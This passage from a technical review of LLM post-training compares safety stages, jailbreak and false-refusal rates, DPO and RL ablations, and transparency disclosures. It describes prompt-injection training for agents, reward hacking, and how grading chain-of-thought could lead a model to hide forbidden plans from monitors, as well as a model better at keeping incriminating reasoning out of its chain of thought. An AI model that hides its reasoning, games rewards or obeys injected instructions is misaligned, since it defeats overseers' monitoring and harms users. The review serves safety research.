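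Suppose the unfiltered model had a 4% violation rate and a 4% false refusal rate. Checking only responses would change these to 1% and 5%, while checking both prompts and responses would change them to about 0.6% and 8%. A filter like this can be adjusted without retraining the model, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

### DeepSeek-R1's late safety reward

DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores each response separately, whereas Meta's safety model learned from comparisons. DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps, on prompts from a set of 12,000. If each step still had 32 questions, those 400 steps covered only 12,800 prompts. These included reasoning and helpfulness prompts, so R1 probably trained on only part of the safety set.

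The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports results on 1,120 safety questions, half in Chinese and half in English. DeepSeek also combined such questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o classified each response as unsafe, a refusal, or a safe answer that addressed the question. Its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample.

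| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
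| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3 on direct questions and far less safe against jailbreaks. The gap on direct questions came mostly from illegal activity, where the unsafe rate was 28.9% for R1 and 17.3% for V3, and harmful behaviour, where it was 32.5% for R1 and 17.5% for V3. The two models were about equal on discrimination. The filtered service had an unsafe rate of 6.6% on illegal activity, and only that result fits DeepSeek's description of R1 as exceptionally good at handling such questions.

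The filter first looks for words on a list of sensitive terms. If it finds one, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the conversation against written safety standards, and the service can withdraw the response. R1's low unsafe rate under jailbreaks comes almost entirely from the filter, which also accounts for most of the refusals. Since R1's weights are public, DeepSeek recommends that other companies add a similar filter.

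The commercial models' results include any filters their developers use, so the fairest comparison with them is the filtered R1. V3 and R1 can be compared directly without filters. DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages and gave full credit for a safe answer, 80% for a refusal and nothing for an unsafe response. V3 scored 75.3% and R1 74.2%, a much smaller difference than in Chinese and English, where the same formula applied to the table's results gives 80.8% for V3 and 73.7% for R1. V3's advantage on direct questions therefore seems to depend heavily on the language.

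### Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

For Kimi K2, Moonshot started with safety prompts written by people and used a model to rewrite them into harder attacks. K2 responded, and another model used a rubric to judge whether each attack had succeeded. The prompts therefore adapt to K2's current weaknesses, much as red teamers do, but the process can find only the kinds of failure that the judge model can detect.

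Nvidia used more safety data at the SFT stage. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia began with about 45,000 English examples from an earlier model. It had matched each prompt with a response policy, and a model had reasoned about the safety guidelines before answering. Nvidia translated the examples into six languages, translated them back into English, and dropped the 10–15% per language whose meaning had changed too much. After balancing, about 15,000 examples remained in each language, about 135,000 in total.

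Translation is an inexpensive way to address the safety problem Meta found in languages other than English, but it doesn't add local context, such as slang or laws that an English prompt wouldn't mention.

Safety was also one of the roughly 15 kinds of task in Ultra's mixed RL stage. Nvidia then trained a specialist teacher to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page to take control of an agent. Nvidia used this teacher in both cycles of distillation.

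In each training task, a user asks for something harmless that requires the agent to read some data. The data contain a hidden instruction to use a different tool, for example to change a record or send information elsewhere. Nvidia had one Nemotron model rewrite the instruction until a second Nemotron model followed it, and kept only the attacks that worked. A program then checks whether the agent makes the forbidden tool call.

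This gives safety training a verifiable reward, which is hard to create for ordinary conversation because people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. But an agent passes if it avoids the particular call the attacker wanted, even if it does something else the user would object to. Nvidia's table of scores after SFT, mixed RL and each merge has no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show how much of the teacher's resistance carried over to the final model.

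### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. The method teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering:

1. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant part of the policy. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer.
2. A judge model that can see the policy removes poor examples.
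3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and uses SFT to train the model on the reasoning and the answers.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers.

The third step is a form of context distillation. Meta's version trained Llama 2-Chat to give safe answers without the instruction that had produced them, while OpenAI's also trains the model to recall the rule and apply it. Recalling the rule could help with borderline requests, since the model can consider why the rule exists and whether it covers the case. The developer can also generate new examples from a revised policy without asking people to write them. But a model can cite the right rule and still apply it badly, and a judge using the same policy may make the same mistake.

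Nvidia's safety SFT data for Ultra resemble the first three steps. Nvidia also generated responses from a policy and included reasoning about the guidelines.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

During the reinforcement-learning step, OpenAI shows its judge the answer but not the chain of thought, in line with its stated practice for automated graders as of September 2026. If a grader penalised a model for writing about a forbidden plan in its chain of thought, the model might learn to carry out the plan without mentioning it there. People and monitoring software would then lose one of their best ways of noticing the plan.

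DeepSeek's safety model for R1 scored the chain of thought as well as the answer. Users of an open model can read its reasoning, so unsafe reasoning can do harm even when the answer is a refusal.

DeepSeek's approach did not solve the problem. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the unfiltered R1 scored 58.0% for safety when DeepSeek judged only the answers and 35.0% when DeepSeek also judged the reasoning. So in roughly a quarter of cases, R1 gave an acceptable answer after unacceptable reasoning. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench scores mainly to copyright-related prompts, such as requests for song lyrics. On the other five benchmarks in the comparison, including the reasoning changed R1's score by about a point or less.

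OpenAI's rule has also proved hard to follow. The company found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some RL runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. According to the review, the graders are language models that score transcripts, and these scores feed into the reward. A pipeline with many graders therefore has many places where someone can include the reasoning by mistake.

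### The case for early training

Anthropic began aligning its 2022 assistant before reinforcement learning by training it to imitate a well-prompted model. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes another early step, in which the model continues to predict whole documents after pre-training, including synthetic stories and other texts about Claude. Anthropic then trains the model on examples of good assistant behaviour and uses reinforcement learning.

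Starting safety training early helps later stages that depend on the model's own output. Meta wanted Llama 2-Chat to follow its safety guidelines before RLHF so that annotators would have better responses to compare. In a pipeline with repeated rounds, a safer model also writes safer examples for the next round. Training on documents could also give the model a general picture of how it should behave, which might help in situations that no example covers. The constitution includes no measurements of this effect.

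The benefit of early safety training may be lost if the developer later restarts from an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek went back to the base model before R1's last SFT stage, so any safe behavior that Dev1 and Dev2 had learned could reach R1 only through that stage's 800,000 examples, three quarters of which were reasoning problems. To keep the benefit in such a pipeline, the developer would have to do the safety training before the checkpoint it restarts from, or reuse the safety data after the restart.

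### The case for late or repeated training

Safety training at the end acts on the model that people will actually use, and no later stage can undo it. The gradient formula for competing domains shows why the order could matter. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r that of the reasoning loss. If a share w of the training signal comes from safety data, a small step changes the safety loss by about:

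ΔL_s ≈ −η · (w · |g_s|² + (1 − w) · g_s·g_r)

Suppose the safety gradient g_s has a squared norm of 1 and its dot product with the reasoning gradient g_r is −0.1, so the two objectives conflict slightly. With no safety data, each step raises the safety loss by 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. If safety data make up 10% of the training signal, each step lowers the loss by 0.01η. A small amount of safety data throughout training could prevent a slow decline in safety, as long as the conflict is mild. If the dot product were −0.5, the same 10% share would still let the loss rise by 0.35η per step, and the developer would need a larger share or another safety stage at the end.

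A second reason to repeat safety training is that new abilities create new ways to fail that earlier training didn't cover. Llama 3 needed separate safety data for long contexts, and Nvidia built a separate teacher model for agents that read untrusted text. Both problems can arise even if the model hasn't forgotten its earlier training.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model trained for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. Better training at an earlier stage might have prevented some of the failures, but OpenAI could not have written examples of problems it hadn't yet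 seen.

### Does reasoning training weaken refusals?

R1's results are consistent with the idea that reasoning training makes a model less safe. On direct questions, its unsafe rate was 7.6 points higher than V3's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A model that reasons at length may also give more detailed help when it does answer. DeepSeek warns that R1's reasoning can make dangerous plans more workable.

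R1 and V3 both started from V3-Base and then went through different pipelines, so R1 had no completed refusal training to lose when it was trained to reason. Its weaker safety could come from the reasoning data, from too little safety data, or from the short time DeepSeek spent on the safety reward. The stage-by-stage scores for R1-Zero, Dev1, Dev2, Dev3 and R1 don't include a safety test. Running the same 1,120 questions on all five would show where safety rose or fell.

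A cleaner test of forgetting would start with V3, train one copy on reasoning alone and another on reasoning plus a little safety data, and measure both throughout training. For agents, the test would also need to cover actions, because a model can refuse a harmful request in conversation and still follow a harmful instruction it finds in a file.

### Does late safety training cost reasoning ability?

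R1's scores in mathematics, science and programming all rose in its final stage, so the safety reward did no obvious harm there. However, DeepSeek kept rewarding correct answers throughout the stage, which could have offset any harm. The same steps also included helpfulness training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the safety reward.

Meta's experiment with six amounts of safety data is better controlled, but Meta scored helpfulness with a reward model and did not test reasoning on problems with known answers. The experiment also predates long chains of thought. A late SFT stage of short refusals might teach a reasoning model to stop thinking too soon, whereas examples that include reasoning about a policy, like OpenAI's and Nvidia's, would keep the usual format of reasoning before answering. To measure any loss of reasoning ability, a developer could train separate copies of one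 reasoning checkpoint on equal amounts of each kind of safety data, then test them on mathematics, dangerous requests and harmless borderline requests.

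## Measured effects of each stage in fully released pipelines

Stage scores for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Nemotron-4 340B show how each model changed during post-training, but not how it would have turned out if the developer had moved or skipped a stage. Finding out takes another training run, which outsiders can do only if the developer has released the data, the code and the checkpoints between stages. With these, a researcher can skip DPO, replace a dataset, or repeat a stage with a new random seed to see how much the scores vary by chance.

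The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has fully released two post-training pipelines. Tülu 3 (2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Olmo 3 (2025) also includes the base models and their pre-training data, so researchers can check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions before reinforcement learning began.

### Tülu 3 at three sizes

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes a single pass through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT used 939,344 prompts. Ai2 kept existing responses written by people or leading models and generated most of the others with GPT-4o. For DPO, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated the answers, which gave 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. Reinforcement learning used 29,946 prompts from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from instructions with checkable constraints.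 At this stage, the 405B model trained only on the MATH problems, for 75 steps.

Ai2 used a version of the DPO loss that divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens, written |c| and |j|:

loss = −ln σ((β/|c|) · ln(π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)) − (β/|j|) · ln(π(j|x) / π_ref(j|x)))

Length-normalised DPO divides each response's total log-probability by its number of tokens. Without this division, raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 would raise the total by 10 for a 1,000-token response but by only 1 for a 100-token response. In an early test, the SFT model averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO 55.2 and length-normalised DPO 57.3. Ai2 tried six settings of the normalised loss and only one of the ordinary loss, so the comparison favours the normalised version. In a later test, PPO did nearly as well as DPO but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

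In the last stage, a correct response receives 10 points and a wrong one receives 0, minus the usual KL penalty. With the 8B model's β of 0.05, a KL divergence of 20 subtracts one point, so diverging that far increases the expected net reward only if the chance of a correct answer rises by more than 10 percentage points.

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RL | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RL | 405B SFT | 405B DPO | 405B RL |
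|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
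| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of the full suite | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 19 to 23 points at every size. Reinforcement learning had smaller effects, mostly on the skills it trained. The 8B model's gains in this stage may be slightly inflated, because Ai2 chose the checkpoint with the best overall results on MATH and IFEval.

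Safety scores fell in the stages after SFT, and the 8B model's fell most on jailbreaks. On one set of jailbreak prompts, its score dropped from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after reinforcement learning. The later stages did make the model better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them, raising its XSTest score from 90.4 to 93.3.

Ai2 repeated SFT with different random seeds to measure chance variation. The average score varied by 0.3 points for the 8B model and 2.6 points for the 70B model. If later stages vary as much, DPO's 4.1-point gain at 8B is clearly real, but its 3.6-point gain at 70B is less certain.

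The repeated runs also made it possible to test weight averaging, which Meta and Google use without publishing a comparison. Models averaged from two SFT runs scored about the same as the best single runs, with 60.2 against 60.1 at 8B and 72.5 against 72.6 at 70B. Averaging runs trained on different data might help more.

### Removing data from SFT

Ai2 held out a second set of benchmarks during development, including DeepMind Mathematics and IFEval-OOD, which has the same structure as IFEval but 52 new constraints. The table shows the effect of removing one kind of data from the 8B model's SFT mix. The persona data are exercises in mathematics, code and following exact instructions that models wrote from the viewpoints of invented people. WildChat contains real users' conversations.

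| Data removed | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Persona | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| WildChat | 70.1 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety | 71.0 | 17.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

Removing the mathematics data lowered scores by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics, so what the model learned from those data carries over to new problems. Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points but did not lower the IFEval-OOD score. The model had apparently learned to follow IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint rather than constraints in general. This casts doubt on other developers' large IFEval gains, including Nvidia's for Nemotron-4.

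The later stages show a similar pattern in mathematics. DPO and reinforcement learning together raised the 70B model's MATH score by 9.3 points but its DeepMind Mathematics score by only 0.1. Lambert and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The models also used LaTeX on DeepMind's problems, where it disrupted their reasoning and interfered with the automatic extraction of their answers.

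### Reinforcement learning with and without DPO

Ai2 also tested whether reinforcement learning needs a preceding DPO stage. It ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K from an SFT checkpoint and from a DPO checkpoint derived from that SFT checkpoint. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the run from the SFT checkpoint needed a larger KL divergence from its starting model to get there. Starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better results on the test problems.

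DPO therefore seems to help more with generalisation than with learning the training problems. But GSM8K has only 7,473 training problems, and each run went through them about 13 times, so the two runs could have reached the same reward by memorising them. Training on a broader set of problems would be a better test.

Ai2 got little benefit from two methods that had worked elsewhere. Rejection sampling gave minimal gains for the computing it required, partly because publicly available judge models often failed to pick the best response. Online DPO, which labels fresh responses during training, barely helped on GSM8K and lowered MATH scores. Lanchantin and colleagues got much better results in mathematics from frequently refreshed DPO, but they checked answers with a program, while Ai2 used a reward model.

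### Strong and weak models in Olmo 3's preference pairs

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three stages to 7B and 32B reasoning models. The SFT set has about 2.3 million examples, with most of the reasoning generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO used 200,000 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat.

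After the SFT stage, further SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B made Ai2's model worse. Ai2 then built preference pairs with responses from Qwen3-32B as the chosen ones and responses from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones, and DPO on these pairs improved the model. This is probably because the two Qwen models write in similar styles, so the responses in each pair differ mainly in their reasoning.

This approach needs no judge because Ai2 assumes that the larger model's response is better, so some labels will be wrong. Nvidia did the opposite for Nemotron-4, sometimes sampling several responses from its best model to make the pairs harder. It had a reward model to tell close responses apart. Ai2 did not use one here, so it needed a large enough difference in quality between the responses to assume which was better.

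| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
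| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The average of the 17 scores Ai2 reports for this model rises from 62.2 to 64.3 after DPO, then to 67.1 after reinforcement learning. DPO helped most on LiveCodeBench, AlpacaEval and the two AIME tests, and slightly lowered both instruction-following scores. Reinforcement learning then raised those two scores by more than 12 points each but barely changed the LiveCodeBench score, even though its training included code.

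In Tülu 3's 8B model, by contrast, DPO accounted for most of the IFEval gain after SFT. Tülu 3's preference data included tens of thousands of prompts with explicit constraints, and such prompts made up a much smaller share of Olmo 3's preference data. Which skills a stage improves may therefore depend more on its data than on its algorithm. Safety scores rose at each stage of Olmo 3 but fell in Tülu 3's 8B and 70B models.

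### Mixing data and extending reinforcement learning

To choose Olmo 3's SFT data, Ai2 trained an older model on a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 examples of another kind added. The base mix averaged 39.2 on nine benchmarks. Adding instruction-following data raised the average to 45.9 and the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered HumanEval from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding real conversations doubled the AlpacaEval score but also lowered the HumanEval score. Every kind of data helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mix includes some of each.

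These tests changed the amount of data along with its type, so part of each gain may come from longer training. They also can't show how two additions interact, so Ai2 tested combined mixes separately.

Ai2 tested the effect of longer reinforcement learning by continuing the 750-step run behind a 32B model it had already released. It trained the model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, reaching 2,300 steps and producing Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as the four 32B SFT runs in its learning-rate search combined.

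Ettinger and colleagues report that the longer run improved performance, and that scores had not fully levelled off when Ai2 reached its compute limit. The extended model scored 78.1 on AIME 2025 and 68.1 on IFBench, compared with 70.9 and 37.3 for Qwen3-32B. On GPQA it scored 57.5, below Qwen3-32B's 67.3. This suggests that much longer training on checkable tasks doesn't make up for weaker scientific knowledge, although the two models also differed in their base models and data.

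### K2-Horizon puts SFT last

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models that are unrelated to Moonshot's K2. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. The release includes 380 checkpoints, the pre-training data, and code that can regenerate the post-training data, though rerunning it may produce somewhat different examples.

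For the largest model, the team reversed the usual order of SFT and reinforcement learning:

1. It took the final checkpoint from mid-training, a late phase of pre-training on selected data. These data already included instructions and records of agents at work.
2. It trained five specialists with reinforcement learning, for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with declining to answer when appropriate.
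3. It merged their weights, which took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains.
4. It tested the merged model and ran SFT on about 330 billion tokens to fix remaining weaknesses, such as unfamiliar agent software.

SFT took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training. Because the model had already seen instructions and agent records, its early reinforcement learning is less like R1-Zero's than the order of the stages suggests.

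The smaller models needed different sequences. For the 3.7B and 7B models, a coding specialist did better when it started from a checkpoint trained on mathematics than from the mid-trained model. These models also tended to repeat themselves endlessly, so the team added a short preference-training stage based on the models' own loops. Reinforcement learning in mathematics made the 0.9B model's outputs lose their variety, so the team alternated mathematics and coding instead. It then replaced the final SFT with distillation from several teachers.

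The largest model came first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks against four other open models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.2. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and was weakest on expert-level science. These results show that a pipeline ending in SFT can produce a competitive model, but they don't show that this order is better than the usual one.

### SFT before or after reinforcement learning

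Smaller controlled experiments favour the usual order of SFT before reinforcement learning. *SRFT* (2025) found that reversing this order gave worse results on every benchmark. When SFT came second, entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, stopped changing after about 90 steps of SFT, which the paper interprets as a loss of the ability to keep learning. Qwen3-32B's AIME score also fell slightly after thinking mode fusion, an SFT stage that followed reinforcement learning.

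K2-Horizon's SFT stage was much larger and taught formats and tasks that the specialists hadn't covered. The loss in *SRFT* may matter less when SFT adds new skills than when it repeats the same kind of mathematics. Running K2-Horizon's SFT before its specialist training would test this.

Even in the usual order, SFT can make the reinforcement learning that follows less effective. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes synthetic reasoning experiments that varied only what SFT taught. After reinforcement learning, models that had been taught the individual skills that make up a solution could handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, while those taught entire solutions generalised poorly. Training on entire solutions encourages a model to reproduce a sequence instead of giving it separate skills to recombine during reinforcement learning.

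A good score after SFT also doesn't reliably predict the final result. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that the best SFT model doesn't always become the best model after reinforcement learning, partly because too much SFT can limit exploration. ByteDance had observed the opposite with Seed1.5-VL. Ai2 chose its SFT checkpoints mainly by benchmark scores, so it could have passed over some that would have improved more later. A developer can avoid this by briefly running reinforcement learning from several SFT checkpoints before choosing one.

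Some researchers combine SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage, as *SRFT* does. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some reported advantages over SFT followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training software, and the two-stage sequence did best once researchers fixed them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also favours separate stages. The survey still concludes that SFT helps later reinforcement learning only under some conditions.

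Model size may be one of those conditions. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on vision-language models, using average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. SFT on 2,000 examples matched reinforcement learning on 20,000. SFT worked better for weaker models, while reinforcement learning gained more from larger models and more data.

### From 8 to 405 billion parameters

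Ai2 used much the same Tülu 3 recipe at three model sizes, so the results show whether stage effects carry over to larger models. DPO had a similar effect on AlpacaEval at all three sizes, but its effect on MATH varied. It raised MATH scores by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, but lowered them by 3.5 at 405B. Reinforcement learning then added 1.7 points at 8B, 0.7 at 70B and 7.4 at 405B. Results from the two smaller models alone would have suggested that DPO accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics.

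Factors other than size could also have contributed. The 405B model had its own preference mix and was trained only on MATH problems in the last stage, and Ai2 could do only limited tuning at that size. But a developer scaling up a recipe would face the same constraints, so whether a stage helps or hurts a specific skill at 70B is a poor guide to its effect on that skill in a model several times larger.

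Olmo 3 was trained to imitate QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which were stronger than its starting model. Gains from imitation are especially unlikely to carry over to a leading developer's largest model, which may have no stronger teacher, as Meta found with Llama 3 405B. Gains from Olmo 3's preference pairs may carry over better, since each pair needs only one response that is clearly better than the other.

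Findings about method are safer to apply to larger models than the scores are. Benchmarks held back from development showed that the IFEval gain at 8B was narrow, and the same check would work on a model of any size. Running repeated seeds would take more compute, but results varied more at 70B than at 8B, which gives no reason to assume that larger models need repeated seeds less.

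## What the reports leave out

Ai2 released enough material for outsiders to rerun Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with a stage changed or removed. Most developers publish only a description, which limits how much of a pipeline readers can reconstruct. The table lists what readers would need for a full reconstruction, with a published example of each item. The last two columns show how far each item is covered by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, and by the public summary of training content that EU law requires.

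| Item | Published example | Transparency index, 2025 | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and number of rounds | Llama 3's six rounds | Stages | No |
| Data sources and proportions | DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 SFT examples, by domain | Yes | Sources only |
| Reward definitions | Llama 2-Chat's combined safety and helpfulness reward | Objective of each stage | No |
| Stopping rules | Olmo 3.1 Think's long run, which ended at Ai2's compute limit | No | No |
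| Compute per stage | DeepSeek's chip-hours for R1-Zero, the SFT data and R1 | Totals only | No |
| Failed runs | DeepSeek's 700-step run that led to reward hacking | Only within total compute | No |
| Score after each stage | Nemotron-4's six checkpoints | No | No |

Data proportions are useful only if it is clear whether they count examples or tokens, because a source can supply few examples but many tokens, as Llama 3's long documents did. A reward definition is useful only if it includes the weight of each part.

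Failed runs affect how far a reader should trust a reported gain. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good recipes, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will typically score about 1.5 points above their average. If the developer publishes only that one, the lucky score looks like an improvement. Ai2's repeated SFT runs showed that chance differences of this size are realistic.

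Even the detailed reports leave out a lot. Meta, for example, published no scores for Llama 3's individual rounds. Developers also tend to mention failures when they justify a design choice, as Nvidia did with its first attempts at merging specialists, so the published failures are probably a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

### System cards from closed developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card or model card with most major models, but these documents deal mainly with capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training in two short paragraphs. OpenAI used filtered, diverse datasets and reinforcement learning, through which its reasoning models "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". This description would fit almost any reasoning model and includes none of the details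 in the checklist.

OpenAI says more about safety training elsewhere in the card. It trained Astra against attacks from an automated red-teaming agent, built protections for users under 18 into post-training, and taught the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. For its fixed set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had generated no training data. This is a good way to check whether the finished model resists unfamiliar attacks, but measuring how much the robustness training contributed would also require a score from just before that training.

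One of the card's safety findings shows why the missing details matter. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A change in rewards is one possible cause, especially since OpenAI had accidentally graded chains of thought while training earlier models. But the section on training doesn't define any rewards, so outsiders can't use it to check this explanation.

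Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives the goal of post-training for Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than the current Opus 5.5, but doesn't describe the stages. Anthropic says it trained the model on a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The model then underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution.

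Google often refers readers to the card for an earlier model. The training-data entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) begins with "Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash." The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data and how they were processed. Yet Google credits Gemini 3.7 Flash with "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". If these came from further training, a description of the older model's data can't explain them. Google has published much more about how it trains Gemma, whose weights it releases.

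### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted a report on a flagship model. The index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The team used AI agents to help find information and checked what they found.

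In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the middle, with an average of 36. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which makes any scores published for individual training stages harder to interpret.

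The drop since 2024 reflects changes to the index as well as changes in companies' behaviour. The team rewrote many indicators and assessed a different group of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

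The index does not score post-training separately. Three indicators on training methods cover whether the developer discloses all its training stages, describes the objective of each, and releases code. Five others mention post-training by name. One of these covers the capabilities it targets, and four cover its safety measures. Indicators on synthetic data, human-written data and teacher models also apply to post-training.

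An indicator can require quite specific information, such as the five largest sources of user data from a company's own products. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google's entry for that indicator opened with a general description of its pre-training dataset and earned no point.

Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team, so the index may partly measure effort spent on the index. But the team did search for public information about the companies that submitted nothing, and an ordinary reader would have at least as much trouble finding it.

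A bigger problem for reconstructing pipelines is that the total score also covers many unrelated subjects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Qwen3, although DeepSeek and Alibaba had both published their sequence of stages and scores for intermediate checkpoints, which is rare. Such details can earn only a few points, and a company loses many more if it says nothing about energy use, user numbers or government contracts.

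### What Nvidia's public recipe can't reproduce

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights, much of its training data and working code, but its *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* states that the reinforcement-learning stage is "not fully replicated". Nvidia has released neither the specialist teachers nor the model from the first cycle of distillation, and the second cycle needs both.

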